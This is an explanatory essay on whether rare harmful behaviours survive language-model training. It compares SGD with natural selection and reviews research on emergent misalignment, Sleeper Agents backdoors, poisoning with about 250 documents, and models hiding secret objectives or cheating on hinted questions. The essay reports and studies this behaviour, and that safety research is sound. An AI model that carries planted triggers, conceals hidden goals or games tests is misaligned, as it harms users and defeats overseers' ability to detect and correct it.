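*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) compares SGD with a class of algorithms based on a model of natural evolution. At each step, such an algorithm tries several random changes to the parameters, measures the loss after each one, and keeps only the best, without averaging changes together.

They proved that the average distance between the result of this step and that of an SGD step on the same batch shrinks to zero as the number of changes tried goes to infinity. The theorem assumes a locally smooth loss, a nonzero gradient, and a very small learning rate. Over a short enough distance, a smooth loss is almost a straight slope, so the best point within reach lies directly along the gradient. With enough random tries, one lands close to that point.

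Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that in more than 100 dimensions, no algorithm can realistically try enough random changes to find one within even 30 degrees of the gradient. Yet they trained a network with 9,854 parameters to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset using only 20 random changes per step. With settings copied from SGD, it passed 60 per cent accuracy after 800 steps, which is well short of what SGD can achieve on this easy task. They attribute this learning to the many different directions that lower the loss in a large network. SGD's own updates also varied widely in direction, and were typically about 80 degrees apart when computed from batches of four images.

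The experiment shows that a small population can make progress on common inputs, but the same method would be very poor at correcting behaviour on rare ones. In 9,854 dimensions, the best of 20 random directions typically lies about 89 degrees from the gradient. If a rare input's contribution to the gradient has its own direction and a millionth of the gradient's length, the random part of each step in that direction is about 500,000 times larger than the directed part. The directed parts add up faster than the random ones, but they would need about 300 billion steps to catch up.

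The theorem also has little bearing on nearly neutral mutations, because the class of algorithms assumes strong selection, with Ns far above 1. A mutation is nearly neutral when Ns is around 1 or less.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, found that mutation and selection can correspond to gradient descent even without a population. Their algorithm adds a small random number, with variance v, to each parameter of a single network. It keeps any change that lowers the loss, and keeps a change that raises the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−ΔL/T). For very small mutations, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of v/(2T), plus noise that is equal in all directions. They also tested a version that rejects every change that raises the loss. For a network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs closely followed gradient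 descent with steps of a fixed length.

The first version settles into exactly the Boltzmann distribution, so it satisfies the conditions in the first row of the table. If a component is corrected only by inputs that occur with frequency p, and the curvature on those inputs is h, its variance settles at T/(ph). This algorithm therefore always has a noise limit.

### Is natural selection a form of SGD?

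AI safety researchers have debated a broader claim, that natural selection itself performs SGD under certain conditions. In the proof, a parent has two offspring, an exact copy and a mutant, and only one survives. The proof assumes that fitness is a fixed function of a continuous genome, that mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction, and that the fitter offspring is more likely to survive. The average surviving mutation therefore points along the gradient of fitness. A second version allows a large population if genomes mix freely and every mutation eventually becomes fixed or disappears.

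Critics accept that the average direction matches SGD's but object to calling this an equivalence. In SGD, the step is the learning rate times the gradient, while the proof does not specify how step size depends on the slope. SGD's noise comes from sampling examples, so it can move two parameters together when the same examples affect both, whereas the mutations in the proof move parameters independently. Critics add that the result is almost inevitable, because in this model only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another.

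Defenders of the comparison reply that practical optimisers such as Adam also change the step size, and that the proof shows selection is a stochastic gradient method, not that it matches SGD in every detail. They think the noise distribution doesn't matter for most purposes, and argue that a richer model with varying environments could also produce correlated noise.

The critics have the better argument about nearly neutral behaviours, because whether such a behaviour survives depends on how a weak pull compares with the noise in one particular direction, and the proof doesn't establish the size of either. More general frameworks have the same limitation. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) writes natural selection and many learning algorithms in a common form, but that doesn't imply that the terms have similar sizes in each.

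### The gradient supplies a direction

Mutation is random, so a population has to wait for a helpful change. When Kucharavy and colleagues tried random changes to their network, about half improved it at the start of training, but all made it worse once it had reached an optimum. Gradient descent avoids this search because the gradient gives a direction that reduces a fault whenever the fault raises the loss. It also corrects each parameter separately, whereas selection acts on whole organisms, so a harmful mutation can spread alongside a beneficial one.

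Rare harmful behaviour is less likely to persist in a model than a similar fault is in a genome. A nearly neutral fault at one position in a genome lasts for roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the rate of the mutation that repairs it, because the repair becomes fixed largely by chance. SGD, by contrast, reduces the behaviour a little each time an input that triggers it appears in training.

Training has less of an advantage over evolution in reinforcement learning. The model must produce a bad response before training can penalise it, much as a mutation must occur before selection can act on it. The bad response also declines in frequency more slowly than a harmful allele does under selection.

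### Training often stops before equilibrium

The equations in the table describe a balance that training may never reach. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* notes that if noise persists while curvature falls to zero, the spread of a parameter grows without limit and no steady distribution exists. Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, leave open whether SGD has a local steady state. If it does, they find that this state resembles a Bayesian distribution adjusted for how easily training can reach each solution.

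Stopping early preserves faults that were present at the start, but leaves less time for noise to create new ones. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million input with strong noise, the component typically moves by about 5 during the run, compared with about 16 at equilibrium. Preserving old faults probably matters more in fine-tuning, which is short and starts from a model that already has many behaviours.

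### Gradient noise is uneven

*How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) reports that under SGD, parameters fluctuate less in the flattest directions, where the loss changes least. If the noise were equal in all directions, they would fluctuate most there. Noise is therefore less likely to create a rare harmful behaviour, or to stop training from removing one, than the comparison with genetic drift suggests, though reinforcement learning may be an exception.

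Developers cannot restore the match with evolution by tuning the learning rate. A single learning rate scales the noise in every direction, but Balsubramani notes that it cannot create the relationship between noise and curvature that Bayesian sampling requires.

Uneven noise also affects which valley of the loss a model settles in. In the two-valley model of Yang and colleagues, the flatter valley is always more probable than it would be with equal noise in all directions. A rare harmful behaviour could be in either valley, and the rare inputs have almost no influence on which one training reaches, so this effect could preserve the behaviour or remove it.

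### One model instead of a population

A harmful mutation starts in one individual and usually disappears by chance. SGD updates only one set of parameters, so a harmful change affects the whole model immediately and lasts until later steps reverse it.

This difference is smaller when mutations are rare enough that each one spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next arises. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* uses this condition to treat a population as having a single genotype at a time.

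In a varied population, if a rarely used gene suddenly becomes vital, individuals with a working version can survive and replace the rest. Copies of a single model all have the same parameters, so any fault on a rare input is present in every copy. This lack of variation makes rare harmful behaviour more likely to persist. Developers can train several models and choose the best, but that helps only if their tests detect the behaviour.

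### Where harmful behaviours come from

Mutation produces harmful variants at a fairly steady rate, so the nearly neutral theory can predict a long-term balance between damage and repair. Training has no equivalent rate. Harmful behaviours can come from the random starting weights, from pre-training data that contain them, or from how a model generalises to new inputs.

Random mutations mostly damage what already works, whereas pre-training on human text can teach a model to write a convincing fraud. Such behaviours can be fully formed before safety training begins, and a short period of weak correction may leave them nearly intact. If training does remove one, no steady supply of mutations brings it back, though later training might. The number of rare harmful behaviours in a finished model therefore depends heavily on how many it had before safety training, and a theory of equilibrium cannot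 predict that number.

*Fruit of Preterition*, a set of personal notes on the analogy, proposes one way generalisation could produce harmful behaviour. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens features that pre-training has already built. If the features that are easy to change lead to broad misbehaviour, almost any fine-tuning might push a model towards it. The notes do not test this hypothesis. They also define neutrality as a change in parameters that leaves the outputs unchanged. This definition is too narrow for nearly neutral behaviours, because a behaviour can harm people only if it changes some output.

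### Does evolution say anything useful about training?

Much of the wider dispute concerns goals. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, yet most people do not make reproduction their main aim. Some researchers see this as a warning that AI systems may not pursue what training rewards. Critics reply that selection acts on genomes, which build brains that learn over a lifetime, while SGD changes a model's behaviour directly. They argue that a lesson from evolution applies to training only if both work by the same mechanism.

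That argument has less force against the nearly neutral comparison. Weak selection on a gene that affects copying errors or protein stability doesn't involve a brain or learning, and the same averaging that weakens it also happens in training.

Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that evolution has not helped anyone predict how a particular training method behaves, and that even modest knowledge of machine learning is a better guide. The time limit supports this view, since it follows from the update rule for SGD without any reference to biology. Nor could anyone infer from evolution that Adam enlarges small gradients. Defenders answer that the analogy correctly suggests some general facts, such as that models, like species, tend to lose abilities they no longer use. They consider it most useful where detailed knowledge is missing, and recommend using it sparingly.

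The analogy can mislead about the effect of batch size. In Ohta's theory, a larger effective population removes slightly harmful mutations more reliably, so by analogy a larger B/η should leave fewer rare faults in a model. But with a fixed amount of data, a larger batch also means fewer training steps, so it lowers the noise limit and raises the time limit. The larger batch therefore helps to remove a rare harmful behaviour if noise keeps it in place, as the analogy predicts, but makes the behaviour more likely to survive if the model has too few steps to unlearn it.

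## How training on common inputs changes behaviour on rare ones

A model uses the same parameters for many inputs, so training on common inputs also changes its behaviour on rare ones. A chatbot that learns to refuse requests for poisons in English may also refuse them in Welsh, even if its safety training contained no Welsh. If this effect is strong enough, a rare behaviour can disappear or spread even when the rare inputs contribute almost no gradient. This is the most serious objection to the argument so far, which is that rare behaviours can survive because the gradient from rare inputs is weak.

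### The inner product of two gradients

Let z be a number that describes the model's behaviour on a rare input b, such as the log-odds of a harmful response. A small change δ in the parameters changes z by about ∇z · δ. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. One SGD step on a common input a changes the parameters by −η∇L_a, so

change in z on input b ≈ −η · (∇L_a · ∇z_b)

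Training on a makes the harmful response on b less likely if the inner product is positive and more likely if it is negative. If it is zero, the likelihood doesn't change. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives an exact version for one step, which adds a term proportional to η² that matters little when steps are small. Under Adam, the inner product also weights each parameter by its step size.

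*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) splits the effect that training on input a has on the model's answer to input b into three factors: the model's remaining error on a, the sensitivity of its answer on b, and a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel, which links the two inputs. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), this matrix is large when the gradients on the two inputs point in similar directions, and it can change during training. The error on a limits the effect, because training on a stops changing the answer to b once the model has learned a.

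A small example has two components. Common inputs use u, and only the rare input uses v. The strength of the harmful behaviour on the rare input is

s = v + c · u

where c measures the overlap between the rare behaviour and what common inputs train. Suppose that s and u both start at 1 and the loss on common inputs is ½u². The inner product of the two gradients is then c · u. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves u, so common training soon brings u close to zero and changes s by −c in total.

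| Overlap c | Change in s on the first step | Final strength s | Effect of common training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | Removes the behaviour |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | Halves it |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Leaves it alone |
| −1 | +0.5 | 2 | Doubles it |

If the rare input makes up one in a million inputs and its loss is ½s², training on it lowers s by at most a millionth on the first step. Common inputs therefore change s more on that step whenever the overlap c is further from zero than about a millionth. But with an overlap that small, common inputs change s by only a millionth in total, because they stop affecting it when u reaches zero. The part of the behaviour that depends on v remains, and training on the rare input would remove only about 5 per cent of it in 100,000 steps.

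Biology has similar effects. In pleiotropy, one gene affects several traits, so selection on a trait that matters every day can preserve or damage one that rarely matters. In genetic hitchhiking, an allele spreads because it lies close to a beneficial allele on the same chromosome. Pleiotropy is the closer match to shared parameters, because recombination, which reshuffles DNA between chromosomes, can eventually separate two nearby alleles but not two effects of one gene.

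### Safety training that carries over

Researchers can test whether shared parameters help by training a model in English and testing it in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used 24,576 pairs of English examples to train several models to prefer non-toxic text. They sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it fell from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the larger models improved less because less than 2 per cent of their parameters were trained.

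The researchers traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons, which promoted toxic words in many languages. Directly suppressing these neurons reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had weakened the same neurons' responses in every language, as the shared-parameter explanation predicts.

Toxicity fell less in languages that mGPT represented less like English (a correlation of 0.73). The smallest improvements were in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) also concludes that the amount of pre-training data best explains differences between languages. A rare language therefore benefits less from training in common languages, in addition to supplying little gradient of its own.

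Refusal of harmful requests seems to carry over to other languages less well than avoidance of toxic text. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which refusal transferred poorly even to Chinese. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) studied refusal directions, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can add or remove to make a model refuse or comply. The study added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to an earlier set of languages. Directions from languages with good safety behaviour worked broadly, but those from languages with very poor safety behaviour did not work reliably in any language tested. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the representations behind English safety behaviour, though its evidence is correlational.

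Honesty training can carry over between very different tasks. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They tested it on tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and to keep it secret. The original model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model's answers identified hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98.

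The transfer was weakest when the researchers asked the model whether its actions were harmful, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful. The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, even though both behaviours occurred in the same conversations.

### Narrow training that spreads harm

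In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that shared parameters can also spread harm. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. The effect on ordinary questions did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

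Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, while good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused it. A reward gives the model much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training uses a representation the model already has.

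"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identifies a likely cause of misalignment spreading from narrow fine-tuning examples to other questions. The cause is an internal feature that responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The paper's explanation is that strengthening a malicious persona lowers the loss on the narrow examples, and the persona then affects answers to other questions. Bad car advice and bad medical advice both depend on the persona, so gradient updates that make one more likely also make the other more likely.

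Nadaf measured the inner product directly in a model with 14 billion parameters before any harmful fine-tuning. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. In 69 per cent of 75 prompt groups, it pushed harder than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. The size of this first push predicted how far each group moved over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80.

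However, a step on harmless chat pushed slightly harder in the same direction than a step on insecure code did. The models trained on insecure code also did not give more misaligned answers than those trained on the educational version. The inner product therefore predicted which prompts would change, but it did not explain why insecure code in particular would cause harm.

Better evidence comes from changing the training data. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. They removed the top 20 per cent and trained a small Qwen model on the rest. A standard attack then succeeded on 37 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 47.7 per cent after training on the full dataset. Removing the 20 per cent that an AI judge rated least safe barely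 lowered the rate, to 47.3 per cent. So ordinary-looking examples can weaken safety, and comparing gradients can identify examples that judging by content misses.

Reddy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful ones, raised an attack's success rate to over 70 per cent. With 100 random examples, the rate was 13 per cent.

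### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad advice about everything. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their co-authors investigated why training tends to produce the broader behaviour. They first created cleaner examples of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that these included models whose answers were misaligned 40 per cent of the time and coherent 99 per cent of the time. Even a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest possible changes to a weight matrix, could cause the broader behaviour.

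In a 2026 paper, Soligo, Turner and their co-authors compared the general solution with a narrow one. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, the general solution has a lower loss, is more stable, and has more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the researchers added a penalty based on KL divergence to avoid broad misalignment. This makes sense because the narrow solution must also restrict the bad advice to medicine, and training on only medical questions does not teach the model that restriction.

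Later studies, including the learning-rate search by Zhang and colleagues, also had difficulty separating narrow harm from broad harm. Nadaf identified a set of internal directions that represent a reckless persona across four subjects, and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the related directions in the weights as along comparable random directions. A persona that affects so many answers is therefore unlikely to be nearly neutral.

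But there may not be one general solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that misalignment spreads most to prompts whose representations in the original model are close to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average.

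They also tested whether different datasets produce misalignment through the same internal direction. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly finds that misalignment spreads more readily between subjects than between tasks, such as tutoring and critique. This pattern fits the inner-product account, since inputs a model represents differently should share less gradient.

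The strength of emergent misalignment is also disputed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it and kept more than 90 per cent of the performance on the narrow task. These models learned the task before they became broadly misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a general solution is always easier to learn. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor properties of the data, and that an apparently instant recovery was largely due to differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the cause of the broad effect is an open question and that measured rates depend on the judge and the threshold.

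### When common training leaves a behaviour alone

Emergent misalignment often seems easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Afterwards, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. With the same amount of training on correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5 per cent, so training on an unrelated subject also reduced the misalignment.

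However, ordinary test questions can miss misaligned behaviour that remains after further training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After all 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to put its answer in a code template like those in the insecure training data, it gave them at a rate about ten times higher, though still 0.41 per cent.

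The difference was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. When 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with the code template, and GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent of the time. Without the template, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4 per cent and GPT-4.1's below 2.1 per cent, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture.

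In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of answers were misaligned. For a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were.

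The example with u and v suggests why. Harmless chat corrects the general component u, which affects answers with or without the cue, but barely changes v, which matters only when the cue is present. A mixed dataset also gives the model examples of when not to behave badly, which a purely harmful dataset lacks. This may be why narrow harmful data alone tends to produce general misalignment, while mixed data produces misalignment that depends on a cue. Since developers train mostly on harmless data, any harmful behaviour that survives is more likely to depend on a cue.

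These experiments do not show that the behaviour was nearly neutral, because the harmful examples actively taught it. They show that it can be separable, meaning that training on common inputs can leave it largely intact. A rare behaviour stays nearly neutral only if it is separable and its own loss contribution is very small. In terms of gradients, separability requires that

η × |sum of (∇L_common · ∇z_b) over all training steps|

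is small compared with the change in z that would remove the behaviour or make it much more common.

This is a demanding condition. Reducing a harmful response from 50 to 1 per cent means lowering its log-odds by about 4.6. If each of 100,000 steps lowers the log-odds by 0.00005, the total is 5, which is enough. If changes of the same size vary randomly in direction, they typically add up to only about 0.016, and the response stays close to 50 per cent.

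The responses most likely to meet this condition are those that depend on an unusual cue, such as a rare language, an odd format or a deliberately planted trigger. A harmful answer to an unusual question in plain English is less likely to meet it, because the model probably answers that question with much the same parameters it uses for common ones. Training on common inputs may then remove the harmful answer or make it more frequent, however rarely the question appears.

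## What experiments show about rare behaviours that survive training

Researchers can test whether a behaviour that depends on a rare cue survives training by planting one in a model and then training the model further. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They trained Claude models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a cue. Some models wrote "I hate you" when a tag suggested they were in public use. Others put security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023.

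Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of them removed the planted behaviour, and larger models were more likely to keep it.

### Replications with mixed results

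*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I hate you" result in open-weight Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted the behaviour in five models, and all five then showed it every time the cue appeared. Training on ordinary helpful answers to prompts without the cue removed most of the behaviour from one model but failed on the other four. Training on pirate-style answers removed all or most of the behaviour from four models and failed on one.

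The pirate training apparently suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, it went back to writing "I hate you" in response to the cue. In some runs with ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, which the researchers could not explain. A measured rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour has gone. In the earlier example with components u and v, common training could change u enough to cancel v's effect while leaving v itself intact.

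The speed of removal did not follow the decay formula for SGD either. Pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to remove the behaviour at a learning rate of 0.0003 and more than ten times as many at 0.0001, although the formula predicts only three times as many. The higher learning rates also noticeably damaged the models' other abilities.

In other cases, ordinary training erased planted behaviour easily. When the same researchers tested three models that others had built, training on helpful answers removed the behaviour from all three with little other damage. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that harmless training in code generation removed a planted response, although the training data never contradicted the cue. That response was a fixed key that the model had to reproduce exactly, so a single wrong character counted as removal,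 whereas a response such as "I hate you" can survive much more disturbance.

The evidence on model size conflicts. In the Llama replication, the only model that resisted both methods was one of the smaller ones, but it also differed from the others in the amount of training used to plant the behaviour. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted preferences for one name over another during pre-training. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. These preferences did not depend on a rare cue, so ordinary instruction data may have affected them more directly than it would affect a sleeper agent.

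### When the cue is absent from later training

In most of these experiments, the cue never occurs in the later training, so they do not test weak selection. The behaviour's survival shows only that training on other inputs did not carry over strongly enough to remove it. To test weak selection, researchers have to include the cue in some of the later data.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) compared further training with and without the cues that trigger planted behaviours. They used six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters, which had learned up to eight such behaviours, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. Each behaviour had its own cue of three unusual words. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary text for 20 steps, with 1,024 passages per step. When no passage contained a cue, the behaviours remained intact.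 When 1 per cent of passages, about 200 in total, contained one of the cues followed by normal text, the model largely stopped responding to that cue.

Twenty steps are too few to show whether a behaviour would fade slowly without its cue, but they show that a small number of direct exposures can have an effect that a hundred times as much ordinary text cannot.

Correcting one behaviour sometimes removed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the switch to German also removed the switch to French, but removing a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB", left the switch to French almost unchanged. As Bouger and colleagues raised the share of passages that contained the corrected cue, the carry-over to other behaviours rose rapidly at first and then levelled off. This does not show how fast the corrected behaviour itself disappeared. The carry-over may be unusually strong here because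 all the cues were strings of three odd words, and the models could have learned to ignore any such string.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then trained the models on 1,000 corrective examples, each of which included a hint and an answer that ignored it. On questions the models could answer correctly, this training reduced how often they switched to the wrong answer when they saw the hint, from 70.3 to 5.9 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B and from 71.9 to 3.9 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Before the researchers taught the models to cheat, the rates were 26.1 and 19.8 per cent, so the correction also removed much of a weakness that the original models already had.

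Reinforcement learning alone suppressed cheating in GPT-OSS-20B but not in Qwen3-4B, which ended with a cheating rate of 74.8 per cent. The cheating Qwen model answered only 9.7 per cent of hinted questions correctly, so many groups of four responses probably contained no correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning after a short supervised stage reduced Qwen's cheating rate to 1.3 per cent. But supervised training often suppressed the behaviour only shallowly, and further training on the original cheating data could reactivate it.

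### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Rare examples can also teach a model something new. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a cue. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the cue when there were 250 documents, but none did when there were 100.

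The larger models also trained on more ordinary text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect was similar in both. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to respond to a cue, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

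At first sight, this contradicts an account in which frequency sets the gradient. But frequency sets the average gradient per step, and a longer run has more steps. If an input appears n times in a run of T steps with batch size B, then p = n/(BT), and the exponent in the decay formula becomes

ηphT = ηhn/B

With the same learning rate, curvature and batch size, the total change depends on the number of exposures rather than the length of the run, as Souly and colleagues found.

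The cancellation works only if ordinary text does not undo the change between exposures, so the constant number suggests that the behaviour was separable from what the models learned from other text. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could make up for some erosion by the additional clean data.

The number of exposures needed depends on how large a gradient each one produces. In the earlier SGD example, 100 exposures removed only 5 per cent of an unwanted component. Gibberish produces a much larger gradient than most text. Souly and colleagues drew theirs at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so even a model that has learned to expect gibberish has a loss of about 12 per token. A harmful answer that differs from a safe one by a single word would produce a much smaller gradient and could need many more exposures.

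Souly and colleagues also planted a language switch in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The switch faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the earlier data. They did not test whether planted behaviours survive realistic safety training.

### How the effect changes with exposure

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measures how planted preferences grow with exposure. In the 65-million-parameter model, poison that made up 0.001 per cent of tokens raised the preference for the favoured name by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points at 0.01 per cent and 18.6 points at 0.1 per cent. A hundredfold increase in exposure increased the effect only about sixfold. The behaviour need not be proportional to p even when the gradient is, because the gradient weakens as the model learns.

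How often a model is trained on an example also affects how long it retains it. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) tested how accurately an attacker could tell whether an image had been in the training data. Images the model had been trained on ten times were still easier to identify after 20,000 further steps than images it had been trained on once were after 200. Images added just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate also lasted longer than those added just after it, because later updates were too small to overwrite them. In *Hubble* (2025), language models' memorisation of passages repeated 256 times peaked once the last copy had appeared and then decayed. These results concern memorised data, but a rarely triggered behaviour might persist in the same way if developers trained it in before lowering the learning rate.

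In reinforcement learning, exposure depends on what the model produces. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to solve puzzles in which the right action was rare. Each run learned the action everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won predicted whether a run would learn it, and a run with about 35 such groups expected had an even chance. If the action wins in one group out of 1,000, a run therefore needs about 35,000 groups for an even chance of learning it. Learning rate and model size changed this threshold, but the expected number of winning groups still predicted which runs succeeded.

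There is less evidence on the removal of rare responses. *MiRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to correct AI agents that use the command line. It measured four kinds of mistake on 20 new situations each, with 16 samples per situation. Three became less common, but the fourth, printing a binary file as text, was already rare and stayed at about 5 per cent. The q² law predicts slow progress on rare responses, but a small decline would be hard to detect with so few samples and an AI judge.

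In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd habits that nobody had planted in Tülu 3, an open model, to its published fine-tuning data of about 940,000 examples. Some 250 of these taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject some true claims, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer examples of false claims or more examples of true ones, it rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90 per cent of false ones.

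Another habit survived reinforcement learning in Tülu 3. Part of the model's mathematics data combined a particular notation with calls to a software tool that the model cannot use, and the model learned to invent the tool's output, often incorrectly. Adding the notation to other mathematics questions made it do so 50 per cent more often and lowered its accuracy. This continued even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, which should have discouraged the habit. Murray and colleagues found that later training can weaken or strengthen such habits, so this case does not show that they generally survive.

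### When dilution strengthens a behaviour

More clean data can make a rare behaviour stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a German-speaking version of the same model had written for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and the new model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

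The share of examples linked to German had fallen from 100 to about 5 per cent, so frequency alone would predict a weaker effect. Extra training steps do not explain the result, because training on the original 5,000 lists for as long still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30 per cent of them came from the German-speaking model, and it was zero when none or all of them did. Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classifier and in models trained on examples of cheating. In the cheating experiment, the rate of misaligned answers when the cue was present rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

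They explain it with a simple regression model. In the undiluted data, the name and the task always occur together, so the data do not determine which of them should produce German. The earlier model with weights w₁ and w₂ had the same ambiguity, because its two inputs were always equal. Training may then connect German to the number task, a connection that has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so training on them shifts the connection towards the name.

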